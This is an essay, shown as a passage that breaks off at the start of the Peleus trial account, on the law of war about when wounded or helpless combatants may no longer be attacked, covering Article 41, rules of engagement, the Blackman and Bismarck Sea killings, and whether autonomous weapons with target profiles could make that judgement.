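# When to stop attacking a disabled enemy, and whether an autonomous weapon can judge it

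## The law of war, rules of engagement and autonomous weapons

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, forbids attacks on enemies who can no longer fight but usually permits attacks on those who are wounded and still fighting. After a first hit, someone has to judge whether the enemy can no longer fight, often within seconds and on poor evidence. Armed forces already have some weapons that strike without a human deciding on each strike, and they are investing in more capable ones, which raises the question of whether a machine could make that judgement.

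In a hypothetical case, a patrol comes under fire from a farmhouse. A soldier shoots back and hits a fighter in the doorway, forty metres away. The fighter falls on top of his rifle. He lies still for a few seconds, and then his right arm moves towards his chest.

From forty metres, a wounded man's movement can look the same for the first half-second whether he is in pain, trying to raise an open hand to surrender, or reaching for a grenade on his vest. If the wound has left him unable to defend himself, the law protects him and the soldier must not fire again. The soldier must also hold fire once the man has made clear that he intends to surrender. If he is reaching for a grenade, he is still fighting and the soldier may lawfully shoot him.

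The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, describes the same difficulty in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025. The paper notes that a wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently from pain, or move towards the enemy line to surrender and get medical care. A person's status can change from lawful target to protected person within seconds.

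The man in the doorway is a disabled threat, a person or machine that has lost some or all of its ability to do harm after a hit. If his hand is closing on the grenade, he is a recovering threat, one that is regaining that ability or is about to. Shooting him again would be a follow-up attack.

### Whom the law allows soldiers to attack

Some people are lawful targets because of the group they belong to. Maya Brehm's *Targeting People* (2019), a policy note for the British organisation Article 36, gives the standard list. It includes members of a state's armed forces, whom lawyers call combatants (army medics and chaplains are an exception), and members of an organised armed group who have a "continuous combat function", which roughly means that fighting is their standing job. Everyone else is a civilian, and a civilian is a lawful target only while taking a direct part in the fighting.

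On the usual reading, soldiers may attack an enemy soldier because of his membership in the armed forces, even when he is doing nothing dangerous, such as sleeping, eating or walking away. Brehm notes a continuing dispute over whether they may do so at any time when they could capture him instead. Whether a person's conduct makes him targetable is harder to judge, because it can depend on his motive. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell for his own profit keeps his protection, but if he takes them to help the other side, he is participating in hostilities and his enemies may attack him while he does it.

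Whether a soldier may shoot a man a second time depends partly on the man's status. A regular soldier remains targetable until something takes him out of the fight, so the soldier facing him needs a reason to stop. A farmer who picked up a rifle that morning is targetable only because he is taking part in the fighting. Once he stops taking part, he may no longer be attacked, regardless of how badly he is wounded.

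The same rule covers both men. No one may attack a person who is *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight", which broadly means captured, surrendering or incapacitated.

Objects cannot be hors de combat. A tank cannot surrender, and being crippled does not protect it. An object may be attacked only if it is a military objective, which means that it makes an effective contribution to military action and that destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks, warships, missiles and military radars are military objectives by nature. A lorry or a hotel may become one when troops use it, and stop being one when they leave. On the ICRC's reading of the test, attacking an object becomes unlawful once destroying it no longer offers any definite advantage. This limit is far weaker than the one that protects people, since it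 depends on what the attacker stands to gain and not on the target's helplessness. People inside a disabled vehicle complicate the matter, because they can be hors de combat.

### Law, policy and rules of engagement

Soldiers in a firefight work from rules of engagement (ROE) rather than treaties. ROE are orders in which a military authority states when, against whom and how its forces may use force. Commanders and their lawyers write these orders within the limits of the law, then usually tighten them for largely non-legal reasons, such as a government's wish to avoid a wider war, keep an ally's support or win over the local population. *Rules of Engagement* (Phillips, 1993), a thesis by a Canadian naval officer, treated ROE as the product of both legal and non-legal factors. The legal factors were the right of self-defence under international law, the laws of war and, for operations at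 home, domestic law on the use of force.

ROE can therefore be stricter than the law, but not more permissive. A commander may order troops not to fire on retreating soldiers whom the law would let them attack, but may not order them to finish off the wounded. An order to leave no survivors is itself a violation of the law of war.

Ney (2020), in *Brief Overview of the Law of War*, a memorandum from the Pentagon's General Counsel, said service members should follow their rules of engagement because the military has reviewed them for consistency with the law of war. They must also refuse clearly illegal orders. Vague orders are probably a more common problem, and Ney said nobody should read one as implied permission to break the law when another reasonable reading is available. Under that rule, an order to "clear the building" does not authorise a soldier to shoot an unconscious man inside.

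ROE also distinguish between membership and conduct. If a military authority has designated an enemy group a declared hostile force, troops may attack its members for belonging to it. Otherwise they must generally wait for a hostile act, which is an attack, or for hostile intent, which is the threat of an imminent one. Much of the detail is not public. The US standing ROE are classified SECRET, and the US military's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) prints only unclassified extracts from them. Outsiders can also consult guides to writing national and multinational rules. These include the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), written by people with British, Canadian, Australian and American military backgrounds, and the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*. Such guides show how staffs draft ROE, but they don't contain the orders given to any particular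 soldier.

### Autonomous weapons and target profiles

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. International forums have no agreed definition, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2026), but the ICRC and the US government describe the core idea in nearly the same words. States are still arguing about whether to adopt binding rules, and Anews reported that they left the question open at a conference in Geneva in November 2026.

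A person switches on an autonomous weapon, and its sensors measure features of its surroundings such as heat, movement, shape, weight, sound or radar reflections. The weapon compares these measurements with a target profile, which is a general description of the kind of thing it is meant to hit. The profile might be the radar signature of a type of warship, or the speed and direction of an incoming missile. When the measurements match the profile, the weapon strikes. The person who switched it on knows the profile but does not choose the individual target or the moment of the strike, and may never learn exactly what triggered it.

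None of this requires artificial intelligence. A landmine fits the description, with pressure on a plate as its entire target profile, and the ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Its other examples of weapons already in service are more elaborate:

- close-in weapon systems, the rapid-firing guns that ships use against incoming missiles;
- active protection systems, which shoot down rockets just before they reach a vehicle;
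- sensor-fused munitions, which detect a target such as an armoured vehicle as they descend;
- some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until something below matches the profile.

Apart from mines, militaries have mostly kept tight limits on how they use these weapons. They typically aim them at military objectives by nature, in places without civilians, and almost always under the supervision of an operator who can call off the attack. Many of the systems are stationary. The ICRC sees these limits weakening as armed forces add AI to targeting, develop swarms and widen the range of targets.

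The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets US policy, does not cover mines. It separates autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An operator who sends a homing missile at a column of tanks on his screen is using a semi-autonomous weapon, provided he can be reasonably sure that nothing else will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. If he sends the same missile to look for any tank of that model, the missile is selecting the target. The directive also defines a subset of autonomous weapons, called operator-supervised systems, which let a person stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

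A remotely piloted drone is different from an autonomous weapon, although people often use "drone" and "killer robot" interchangeably. Autonomy here depends on who selects the target. If a pilot on the ground watches the video, picks the target and fires, the drone is no more autonomous in this sense than a rifle, even if it flies and navigates by itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) notes that some weapons could already run fully autonomously and remain semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

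The definition also excludes software that only advises, such as a program that sorts through surveillance footage and recommends targets while a person decides whether to strike. This is the least secure of the boundaries. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. The argument has some force, because a person who approves each recommendation in a few seconds may add very little judgement. Revised US targeting doctrine also foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried in June 2026. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. In the same month a presidential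 memorandum ordered an update of the US directive within 90 days, so the 2023 wording of the American definitions may change.

A soldier can see a disabled enemy move before deciding whether to fire, but the user of an autonomous weapon decides when activating it, perhaps hours before a strike and without a particular person in mind. Lawyers disagree about when an attack with such a weapon legally begins. The ICRC puts it at activation, and concludes that the user must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, allowing for any change in circumstances that the user could reasonably foresee. Users can manage this for a gun that fires only at incoming missiles. It is much harder for a weapon that strikes people, because its target profile would have to cover all the ways in which a person can stop being a lawful target.

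### Two kinds of error

Whoever decides on a follow-up attack, or designs a machine to carry one out, risks either hitting someone who was already harmless or sparing someone who then kills.

Mistaken attacks and mistaken restraint harm different people. A mistaken attack usually kills the fallen fighter and may also harm bystanders. The soldier who fired survives, though he may face a criminal investigation. Mistaken restraint harms the soldier himself, others in his patrol, or civilians they were there to protect. The law therefore asks a soldier at close range to risk his own life for the benefit of a man who was trying to kill him a minute ago, and it would be odd to expect him to weigh the two errors with complete detachment.

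When the evidence is fixed, reducing the risk of shooting a harmless fighter increases the risk of sparing a dangerous one. Suppose ten fighters fall and each then moves an arm in the same way, but only two are reaching for a weapon. If a soldier fires whenever an arm moves, he kills eight harmless people, and if he never fires, he leaves two armed men free to use their weapons. No rule based only on the arm's movement can avoid both results. To do better, the soldier needs more information, more time, or enough cover to wait safely.

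More information does not always help. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes commanding a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers with high-powered scopes reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. The mistake was about who was there, not whether a fallen enemy was still dangerous, but it shows that several sources can agree and still be wrong, and that a mistaken attack can harm the attacker's own side.

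Under treaty law, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must presume that the person is one. The United States adopted a version of that presumption in its law of war manual only in July 2023. *DoD’s law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023), a commentary on a Duke University site, objected that the change could endanger both groups. How far the presumption protects a uniformed soldier who may or may not be incapacitated is less clear. Brehm's note for Article 36 applies it whenever there is doubt about whether a person is a legitimate target. The treaty wording is narrower and refers to doubt about civilian status. The soldier is plainly not a civilian, so on the narrower reading the presumption does not protect him.

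Designers of autonomous weapons have to decide beforehand how to balance the errors. The Department of Defense directive requires them to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Its glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, not as achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging. This is sensible, since a weapon that never fires is of no use, but it leaves open what level is acceptable and for whom.

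When to stop firing ought to depend heavily on the target. A ship's defensive gun that keeps firing at a disabled missile wastes ammunition the crew may need for the next one, but if it stops too early, the missile may kill them. A designer can reasonably set that gun to fire again when its sensors cannot confirm that the missile is disabled. The same setting in a weapon aimed at people would kill wounded men whenever its sensors could not detect that they were helpless. Holding fire may also risk less when the weapon is unmanned. If a fallen man then throws a grenade, the loss may be only a machine, unless soldiers or civilians nearby were relying on it.

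## When a wounded or helpless combatant may no longer be attacked

The usual definition of hors de combat comes from Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. The idea is much older. Major R. Scott Adams, an American officer writing in the Harvard National Security Journal, traces it to Sanskrit poems of about 200 BC, which told soldiers not to strike a badly wounded man. In the American Civil War, the Lieber Code, the Union army's rules of conduct, made it a crime to inflict further wounds on an enemy already "wholly disabled". Soldiers have often ignored this principle. Adams notes that British troops slashed at French bodies on the field at Waterloo, and that both sides in each world war routinely stabbed fallen men, dead or alive.

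### Article 41, clause by clause

Under Article 41, nobody may make a person the object of attack after recognising that he is hors de combat, or when the circumstances are such that they should recognise it. The ICRC sets out three ways in which a combatant gains that status:

- he is in the power of the opposing side;
- he clearly shows that he intends to surrender;
- he is unconscious, or wounds or sickness have incapacitated him in some other way, and he therefore cannot defend himself.

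Any one of these conditions is enough to protect a combatant from attack, but only while he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

The words "should be recognized" mean that a soldier can violate the article through carelessness, for example by firing at an obviously unconscious man without noticing his condition. He may not have committed a war crime, however. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, the philosophers Umbrello and Wood (2021) point out that the Protocol's criminal provision covers only an attacker who knows that his target is hors de combat.

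The older Hague Regulations prohibited killing or wounding such people, whereas the Protocol prohibits making them the "object of attack". According to the ICRC's explanation, which Adams quotes, the drafters chose this wording to make clear that they were forbidding deliberate attacks, not the incidental effects of attacks aimed at something else. Soldiers may not target a helpless man in a bunker, but his presence does not automatically protect the men beside him who are still shooting.

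A prisoner is the clearest example of someone in the enemy's power, and his captors may not kill him even if he has become inconvenient. The Case Matrix Network's online guide to evidence and case law for war crimes lawyers cites the trial of two German soldiers, Gunther Thiele and Georg Steinert. Their unit was holding a wounded American officer while hiding from American troops who had closely surrounded it. Thiele received an order to kill the officer and passed it to Steinert, who carried it out.

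Article 41 also covers a man who can no longer fight but has not yet been taken prisoner. How far "in the power" extends beyond custody is disputed. Jean de Preux, who wrote the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the article, said that people fall into a side's power when that side can impose its will on them. He added that a defenceless adversary is hors de combat "whether or not he has laid down ...", which, read broadly, could include a healthy man with a rifle.

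Surrender on land requires no set procedure. A soldier usually surrenders by laying down his weapon and raising his hands, though the enemy may not be able to see him do so.

To be protected on the ground of incapacity, a combatant must be incapacitated by a wound or sickness and unable to defend himself as a result. De Preux was explicit that the duty to hold fire arises because the person cannot defend himself, not because he is wounded or partly disabled.

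The condition about hostile acts covers more than firing a weapon. One standard commentary on the Protocol, which the Case Matrix Network quotes, includes any act showing that the person is still taking part in the battle or directly supporting it. A man with a shattered pelvis who is calling out corrections to a mortar team is still taking part. The condition about escape is harder to apply. The treaty's wording applies it to all three routes, but the guide applies it only to people who are in enemy hands or have offered to surrender. The guide's reading is more sensible, since a wounded man whom nobody has captured has nothing to escape from.

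### Custom, the 1949 Conventions and the American manual

The Protocol mainly governs wars between states, and the United States has signed but never ratified it. These limits matter less than they might seem because the ICRC's study of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states, includes nearly the same definition and applies it to civil wars too. The study also lists shipwreck as a cause of defencelessness. In civil wars, Article 3 common to the four Geneva Conventions requires humane treatment for anyone placed hors de combat by "sickness, wounds, detention, or any other cause" (quoted in the ICRC's *Commentary of 2016 Article 3*, 2016). Common Article 3 does not define hors de combat, and Adams observes that Article 41 informs targeting decisions in these wars even though it does not formally apply.

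Article 8(2)(b)(vi) of the International Criminal Court's Statute makes it a crime to kill or wound a combatant who has laid down his arms or no longer has any means of defence (Dahl 2017, a lecture by Norway's former Judge Advocate General). Michael Cottier, whose commentary the Case Matrix Network quotes, takes this older wording to mean what modern lawyers call hors de combat.

The First Geneva Convention of 1949, which focuses on medical care, obliges armies to respect and protect wounded and sick soldiers but does not state how badly hurt a soldier must be. Article 8 of the Protocol later defined the wounded as people who need medical care and refrain from any act of hostility. A man with a broken wrist who has stopped fighting fits that definition, although he could still fire a pistol with his other hand. It is doubtful whether Article 41 protects him, because he can defend himself.

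Lawyers who start from the medical definition reach a more protective rule. The Opinio Juris blog post *My Response to Ken About Bin Laden's Death* (2012) argued that a wounded soldier is presumed hors de combat and loses that status only through a positive act showing that he means to fight on. This view fits Article 8 well but is harder to reconcile with de Preux's insistence that the duty comes from incapacity, not from the wound.

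The US Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) lists much the same categories as Article 41, with the same two conditions, and adds people parachuting from aircraft in distress. But its section on wounds requires a person to be "wholly disabled from fighting". The manual does not define this phrase, which derives from the Lieber Code. The presumption that the department added in July 2023 refers to "persons" and is not obviously limited to civilians, so it might protect a wounded soldier in a doubtful case. However, the department kept the "wholly disabled" sentence, and military lawyers were still arguing about it in 2024.

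### How badly hurt a man must be

In the Lieber Institute's *Hors De Combat* (2024), Major Adam Reitz, an Air Force lawyer who teaches at the US Army's legal school, describes a classroom exercise. Instructors show military lawyers the manual's test, then give them a case. An infantry soldier is advancing when a bullet hits him in the thigh. He drops his weapon, reaches into his first aid kit to dress the wound, and screams for a medic.

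A vocal majority always answers that the wounded enemy is still a lawful target, usually because the gun is within his reach. When the instructors make the wounded man an American, the majority decides that he is hors de combat because he is hurt, has no weapon in his hands and is treating his wound.

This is a teacher's report without figures, and the students may have imagined themselves as the shooter in one version and the victim in the other. It still suggests that the test does little to constrain the people applying it. Reitz blames the wording, at least partly. Read literally, "wholly disabled from fighting" would leave a man with a gunshot wound unprotected as long as he could throw a punch.

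Reitz wants the manual to adopt the language of Article 41 and add practical examples. Paralysis, a sucking chest wound, or a wound that takes up all of a soldier's attention would suggest that he is protected from attack, while a weapon still in his hand or a hand hidden inside his shirt would suggest that he is not. By these signs, the man with the thigh wound is protected until he reaches for the gun.

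That answer is humane and probably right, but the treaty wording alone does not settle it. A man who could pick up a rifle from beside him is not literally incapable of defending himself, and a student determined to shoot him could make that argument under Article 41 as well. The examples would give more guidance than the new sentence, especially the one stating that a soldier who drops his weapon because of a wound is, in practice, unable to defend himself while both his hands are in view.

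Matt Montazzoli, a US Army lawyer, sets the threshold higher in the Lieber Institute's *Down Is Not Always Out* (2021). He agrees that the wound must leave the soldier unable to defend himself, and that the test is what a reasonable person would recognise with the information available at that moment. But in cases of doubt, he argues that an enemy soldier who was a lawful target before the wound remains one until the attacker is reasonably certain that he is out of the fight. Lying still is not enough, and visible wounds probably aren't either, unless they clearly show that he is helpless. His examples of clear signs are decapitation and a pool of blood large enough to show that the wound is mortal, which puts the threshold close to death.

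The practical disagreement is therefore mostly about whether to presume, in cases of doubt, that a clearly wounded man is protected. Reitz would presume that he is, as the Opinio Juris post does, while Montazzoli presumes that he is not. The text of Article 41 contains neither presumption, although "should be recognized" implies that the duty not to attack begins only when there is some evidence that a person is hors de combat.

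Even on Montazzoli's view, soldiers may not shoot every fallen enemy as a precaution. He describes automatic "security rounds", "double-taps" and "death checks" as unlawful, because a general worry that enemies sometimes play dead is not evidence about the man in front of the soldier. The soldier needs a good-faith belief that this particular enemy is still in the fight.

### Five test cases

A wounded man who is still firing is a lawful target, even if he has lost both legs. De Preux wrote that soldiers need not hold back from attacking someone who is firing or preparing to fire, "regardless of the severity of his wounds". Because this includes someone who is still preparing, the patrol in the farmhouse case need not wait for the fighter in the doorway to pull the pin from his grenade.

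The law fully protects an unconscious man from deliberate attack, even if he never surrendered and is lying on a loaded rifle. The American manual asks the wounded to make their condition clear if possible, but an unconscious man cannot do this, and from a distance he looks like a man taking cover.

Sleeping soldiers are a harder case. The Department of Defense manual justifies attacking them on the grounds that, as members of a force, they share its hostile purpose and it can send them into combat at any time. The manual cites a rules card, carried by the 101st Airborne Division in Iraq in 2003, that allowed soldiers to shoot an unarmed enemy soldier who did nothing except stare at them. But de Preux wrote that Article 41 protects an unarmed soldier surprised in his sleep.

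Distance may partly reconcile the two. An air force that bombs a barracks at night attacks men who are not in its power in any ordinary sense, but a patrol standing over an unarmed man in bed can already impose its will on him, so he is close to being a prisoner. De Preux went further and included soldiers on leave, which American practice plainly does not accept.

A retreating soldier is a lawful target. He can still fight, has not offered to surrender, and may be moving to a better position. Running away is not a hostile act, but a soldier who is not hors de combat can be lawfully attacked without committing one. The position of a civilian who has joined an ambush is less obvious. The US Department of Defense counts withdrawing from an attack as participating in it, so he also remains a target as he leaves. On the American view, he remains a target between attacks too if he regularly takes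 part in them.

A wounded man who can still crawl falls between these cases. Crawling shows that he is conscious and has some strength, but he may still be unable to defend himself. If he is crawling towards a weapon, he is preparing to fight. If he is unarmed and crawling to a ditch for cover, the only argument for attacking him is that he is trying to escape, and on the narrower reading of that condition he is not escaping from anyone. He should be protected when his wound has plainly incapacitated him. Under Montazzoli's presumption, though, an attacker who cannot tell how badly the man is hurt could lawfully shoot him.

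### Whether the status depends on the enemy

Umbrello and Wood argue that hors de combat status is relational, meaning that it depends on what each side can do to the other and cannot be determined from one combatant's condition alone. For example, a man with a broken leg and a pistol is dangerous to a medic on foot but harmless to a tank.

Umbrello and Wood's main example, Tanker, is set in the First Gulf War. A Coalition tank brigade is crossing the desert, far from civilians and other friendly troops, when it meets a platoon of Iraqi infantry. The tankers can see that the Iraqis have only small arms, and they see no sign of a radio that the platoon could use to report the tanks' position. The Iraqis are healthy and have not surrendered, but their weapons cannot harm the tanks. Umbrello and Wood conclude that from the tankers' point of view these men are out of combat, and that the tankers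 may not simply kill them. The tankers may drive past, disarm them or take them prisoner. The Iraqis lose this protection if they refuse an order to throw down their rifles.

In the second version, Tanker with Trooper, Coalition foot soldiers are travelling with the tanks. The Iraqis are even more outmatched and have no better defence than before, but they are lawful targets because they can shoot the foot soldiers.

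A defenceless soldier cannot protect himself from an attack, while a powerless one cannot harm anybody on the other side. If defencelessness alone protected soldiers from attack, most air strikes on infantry would be illegal, which no army accepts. Umbrello and Wood therefore propose reading de Preux's "defenceless adversary" as a powerless one. Under this reading, an aircraft may attack men who cannot shoot it down, provided they threaten troops on the ground.

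They acknowledge that a rule protecting everyone who cannot currently hurt anyone would protect a large part of any army. For example, a train carrying tanks and crews towards a distant front is not in combat and may have no defence against aircraft, yet the law has always allowed an enemy to attack it.

Their reply begins by admitting that they have no direct answer. They then point out that the existing law is not fully coherent either, since it protects a man knocked unconscious in battle and not a man asleep in his barracks, so similar cases may end up with different treatment. Finally they alter the example. Suppose that the train is on the far side of a deep river and every bridge strong enough to carry it has been destroyed. If the bridges are certain to stay down, the crews have no way of reaching the war, and Umbrello and Wood think that nobody should attack them. (The tanks themselves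 have no such status, and the authors accept that an enemy might still destroy them if it could spare the crews.)

The altered example is persuasive about the trapped crews, but it does not support the claim that the platoon in Tanker may not be attacked. The train remains a target because it will later deliver its soldiers to the front, and the Iraqi platoon can also walk away and fight somebody else later. If future usefulness makes the men on the train targetable, it ought to do the same for the platoon, unless the tankers know that these men will never meet anyone they can hurt. Umbrello and Wood limit the case to tankers who are nearly certain that the Iraqis are powerless against them, but that certainty covers only one encounter.

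State practice also counts against Umbrello and Wood's view, since the American manual does not protect a healthy, armed platoon that has not surrendered. They concede that people can reasonably disagree about the case and do not insist that the Iraqis must count as hors de combat. A weaker version of their claim is much easier to accept, namely that for someone already wounded, "incapable of defending himself" has to mean incapable against the force actually facing him.

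The theory makes it hard for an autonomous weapon to judge who is hors de combat, because the answer can depend on whom the combatants are able to harm. In another of Umbrello and Wood's cases, an autonomous Reaper drone on its way to strike an insurgent leader passes over a heavily armed company in the hills. Umbrello and Wood assume that the company cannot harm the drone, although Houthi forces in Yemen have shot down Reapers. On that assumption, the men are arguably hors de combat. If the drone is instead escorting a team of Navy SEALs through the same hills, the same men are targets. A sensor that examined only the men could not distinguish the two situations. Umbrello and Wood conclude that no single standard could be programmed into all such weapons, and that commanders must be able to change the settings as the situation changes.

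### The killing in Helmand

On 15 September 2011, in Helmand province, Afghanistan, a British Apache helicopter fired on an insurgent in an open field and wounded him severely. A Royal Marines patrol under Sergeant Alexander Blackman went to check the result and found the man alive. The marines took his rifle, magazines and a hand grenade. They moved him to the edge of the field, out of view of their headquarters, and Blackman told the men who were giving first aid to stop. When the helicopter was out of sight, Blackman shot the man in the chest with a pistol at close range.

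A marine's helmet camera recorded the killing. Blackman told the dying man, "It's nothing you wouldn't do to us." He then told the patrol that the matter should go no further, and added, "I've just broke the Geneva Convention."

This case raises few of the difficulties of the earlier ones. The man was badly wounded and disarmed, with an enemy patrol standing over him, and he was not fighting or trying to escape. He was therefore hors de combat both by incapacity and by being in the patrol's power. Protocol I did not formally apply because the war against the Taliban was not between states, but common Article 3 protected him in the same way. Adams recounts that seven years earlier in Fallujah, a US Marine shot a wounded insurgent, and an internal investigation justified the shooting mainly because the man might have been feigning. Blackman's patrol, however, had already searched its prisoner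 and taken his weapons.

At his court martial in 2013, Blackman said he had believed the man was already dead and had fired into the body in anger. The court rejected this and convicted him of murder. He received a life sentence with a minimum term of ten years. In 2014 an appeal court upheld the conviction but cut the minimum term to eight years.

In March 2017 the Court Martial Appeal Court replaced Blackman's murder conviction with one for manslaughter on the ground of diminished responsibility. New psychiatric evidence indicated that he had an adjustment disorder, a condition brought on by stress, when he fired. The judges found that the disorder, together with the strains of his tour, had substantially impaired his ability to form a rational judgement and control himself. They sentenced him to seven years, and he was released the following month because of the time he had already served.

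Diminished responsibility is a partial defence that concerns the killer's state of mind, so the 2017 ruling did not make the wounded man a lawful target. A more precise definition of incapacity would not have saved the man either, because Blackman's own words showed that he knew the rule. The failings the case exposed were in Blackman's mental state and in the supervision and support he received at an isolated post.

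## Disabled enemies who might return to the fight

Some attackers have defended killing helpless survivors by saying that the survivors would not have stayed helpless. Alexander Blackman never claimed that the man he shot might have fought again. According to this defense, the argument from recovery, a disabled enemy is still in the fight because he may regain the means to do harm. Since soldiers may attack an enemy who is still in the fight, the argument concludes that they may attack him now.

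The last step is legally sound when applied to enemy fighters. The first is true of nearly everyone who survives an attack, so soldiers cannot use it to distinguish people they may shoot from those they must spare. The argument therefore depends on the second step, and on how likely the recovery must be, how soon it must happen and whose help it may involve.

### What kind of recovery could matter

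Article 41 protects a soldier whose wound has left him unable to defend himself, even if he is likely to recover and fight again. A broken thigh bone, for example, can leave a soldier defenseless today, though he will probably walk again within a year and his army will probably send him back to the front.

A quick recovery is more worrying, because a man knocked out by a blast may wake in two minutes with his rifle beside him. Yet Article 41 protects unconscious people regardless of how soon they might wake. Soldiers nearby can take the rifle, but those two hundred metres away can only watch him and fire if he wakes and reaches for it, at some risk to themselves.

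Many survivors cannot recover without help from their own side. Additional Protocol I treats people in the water as shipwrecked throughout their rescue, provided they refrain from hostile acts. A swimmer who waves to a friendly warship therefore remains protected, but he would lose that protection if he began directing its guns. The warship is a lawful target, so an attacker can spare the swimmer and still deal with the danger from the ship.

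The argument has some basis, because the law lets armies act on what an enemy will do later, as in the American rule on sleeping soldiers. A wounded man may also fight again eventually. But states agreed to suspend that general rule for the wounded, so an attacker who relies only on a wounded man's possible return to combat is applying the rule where it was suspended.

The main objection comes from Anderson and Orpett (2025) in *The Troubling Defense of the Second Strike*. Comrades might rescue almost any shipwrecked or wounded combatant, who might then fight again, so they argue that an exception based on that possibility would leave the rule protecting almost no one. Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers* adds that enemies could use the same reasoning against American service members. That reasoning would also permit attacks on prisoners, since prisoners sometimes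 escape.

Just Security quotes a commentary on the San Remo Manual, an influential restatement of the law of naval warfare (and a different work from the Sanremo handbook on ROE). Under the commentary, attacking people in lifeboats is a war crime, even if they are fit and might take part in hostilities again, unless they "actually start committing hostile acts again".

The argument's defenders can best reply by citing that last condition. Survivors are protected only while they abstain from hostile acts, so an attacker can point to what a survivor is already doing instead of predicting what he will do next month. Soldiers may shoot a wounded man who is crawling to a machine gun, even though he has not yet regained the means to hurt anyone. Most survivors do nothing like this and keep their protection, so this version of the argument does not overturn the rule.

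It also shifts the dispute to what counts as a hostile act. Crawling to a machine gun shows that a man is still taking part in the battle. Swimming towards land, climbing onto a hull and waving at an aircraft do not, because a drowning man with no wish to fight would do all of them. When an act could be either hostile or an attempt to survive, the attacker needs further evidence of hostility, such as a weapon in the man's hand or a radio message to a gun crew. Merely having a weapon or a radio is not enough. Military pilots carry both, as Just Security notes, and they don't lose protection for that reason when they come down in the sea.

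### Who counts as shipwrecked

The best-known uses of the argument concern survivors at sea. The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 protects members of the armed forces after shipwreck "from any cause", including a forced landing by an aircraft. Additional Protocol I widened the definition of "shipwrecked" to anyone, military or civilian, who is in peril at sea or in other waters as a result of misfortune and refrains from any act of hostility.

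Neither definition requires a wound, and a shipwrecked person does not have to surrender to be protected. A healthy sailor on a raft is shipwrecked because of where he is, whereas a healthy soldier in a field has to surrender or fall into enemy hands before the law protects him.

The American definitions are slightly narrower. The Department of Defense manual covers people "in distress at sea or stranded on the coast who are also helpless", but only if they need assistance and care. The US Navy's handbook for commanders excludes combatants who are heading ashore in a seaborne attack, unless they are clearly in distress and need help. This exclusion makes sense because marines in a landing craft are also in a small boat on open water, but they are taking part in an attack.

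The commentary on the Second Convention requires more of attackers when the vessels are small and carry few people. Attackers can then see when a survivor stops fighting, so under the commentary they must watch for that moment and be ready to break off the attack. The Navy handbook also requires forces to search for and rescue the shipwrecked after an engagement, as far as their own security allows.

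### The Battle of the Bismarck Sea

Early in March 1943, American and Australian aircraft attacked a Japanese convoy carrying nearly 7,000 soldiers to Lae, a garrison on the coast of New Guinea. They sank all eight transports and four of their eight escort destroyers. Over the next few days, Allied aircraft and American torpedo boats machine-gunned survivors in lifeboats, on rafts and in the water.

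Some of the airmen wanted revenge because Japanese fighters had fired on an American bomber crew as they parachuted. The military justification was that the Japanese soldiers could return to the fight. Samuel Eliot Morison, the American naval historian, accepted this argument after the war, reasoning that Japanese soldiers did not surrender and that these men were close enough to shore to land and join the garrison.

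This was reasonable as a forecast. The survivors were trained soldiers on their way to a battle, and their own side held the nearby coast. Japanese destroyers and submarines rescued many of them. Others drifted to land, and Australian patrols killed or captured more than a hundred of them on Goodenough Island. Survivors were therefore fairly likely to be rescued or reach land within days.

The legal case was much weaker. A Hague Convention of 1907 already required both sides to search for the shipwrecked after a battle and protect them from ill-treatment. The modern Navy handbook's exclusion does not fit most of these men, who were reinforcements bound for a port that Japan held and were plainly in distress once their ships had sunk. Morison's point about surrender does not help, because the shipwrecked do not have to surrender to be protected. Those who reached land became ordinary enemy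 soldiers again, and Allied troops could fight them, as the patrols on Goodenough did.

A lifeboat full of armed, uninjured soldiers rowing towards their own lines a mile away would be a harder case. They are continuing the journey that the attack interrupted, and they will be able to fight within the hour. The San Remo commentary would still protect them until they did something hostile. A commander relying on the Navy handbook could argue that they are hardly in distress and are proceeding ashore to fight, although the handbook's wording refers to a seaborne attack, not to troop movements by sea in general. The argument from recovery is most plausible here because the men are armed, organised and barely in danger, unlike men holding on to wreckage.

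No Allied court tried anyone for the shootings. This shows what one side was willing to excuse in a bitter campaign, but it is weak evidence of what the law allowed.

### The Peleus trial

In March 1944 the German submarine U-852 sank the Greek steamer *Peleus* in the South Atlantic. The submarine's commander, Heinz-Wilhelm Eck, surfaced among the rafts and wreckage that survivors were clinging to. For about five hours his crew fired machine guns and threw grenades. Only three of the steamer's crew were still alive when another ship found them.

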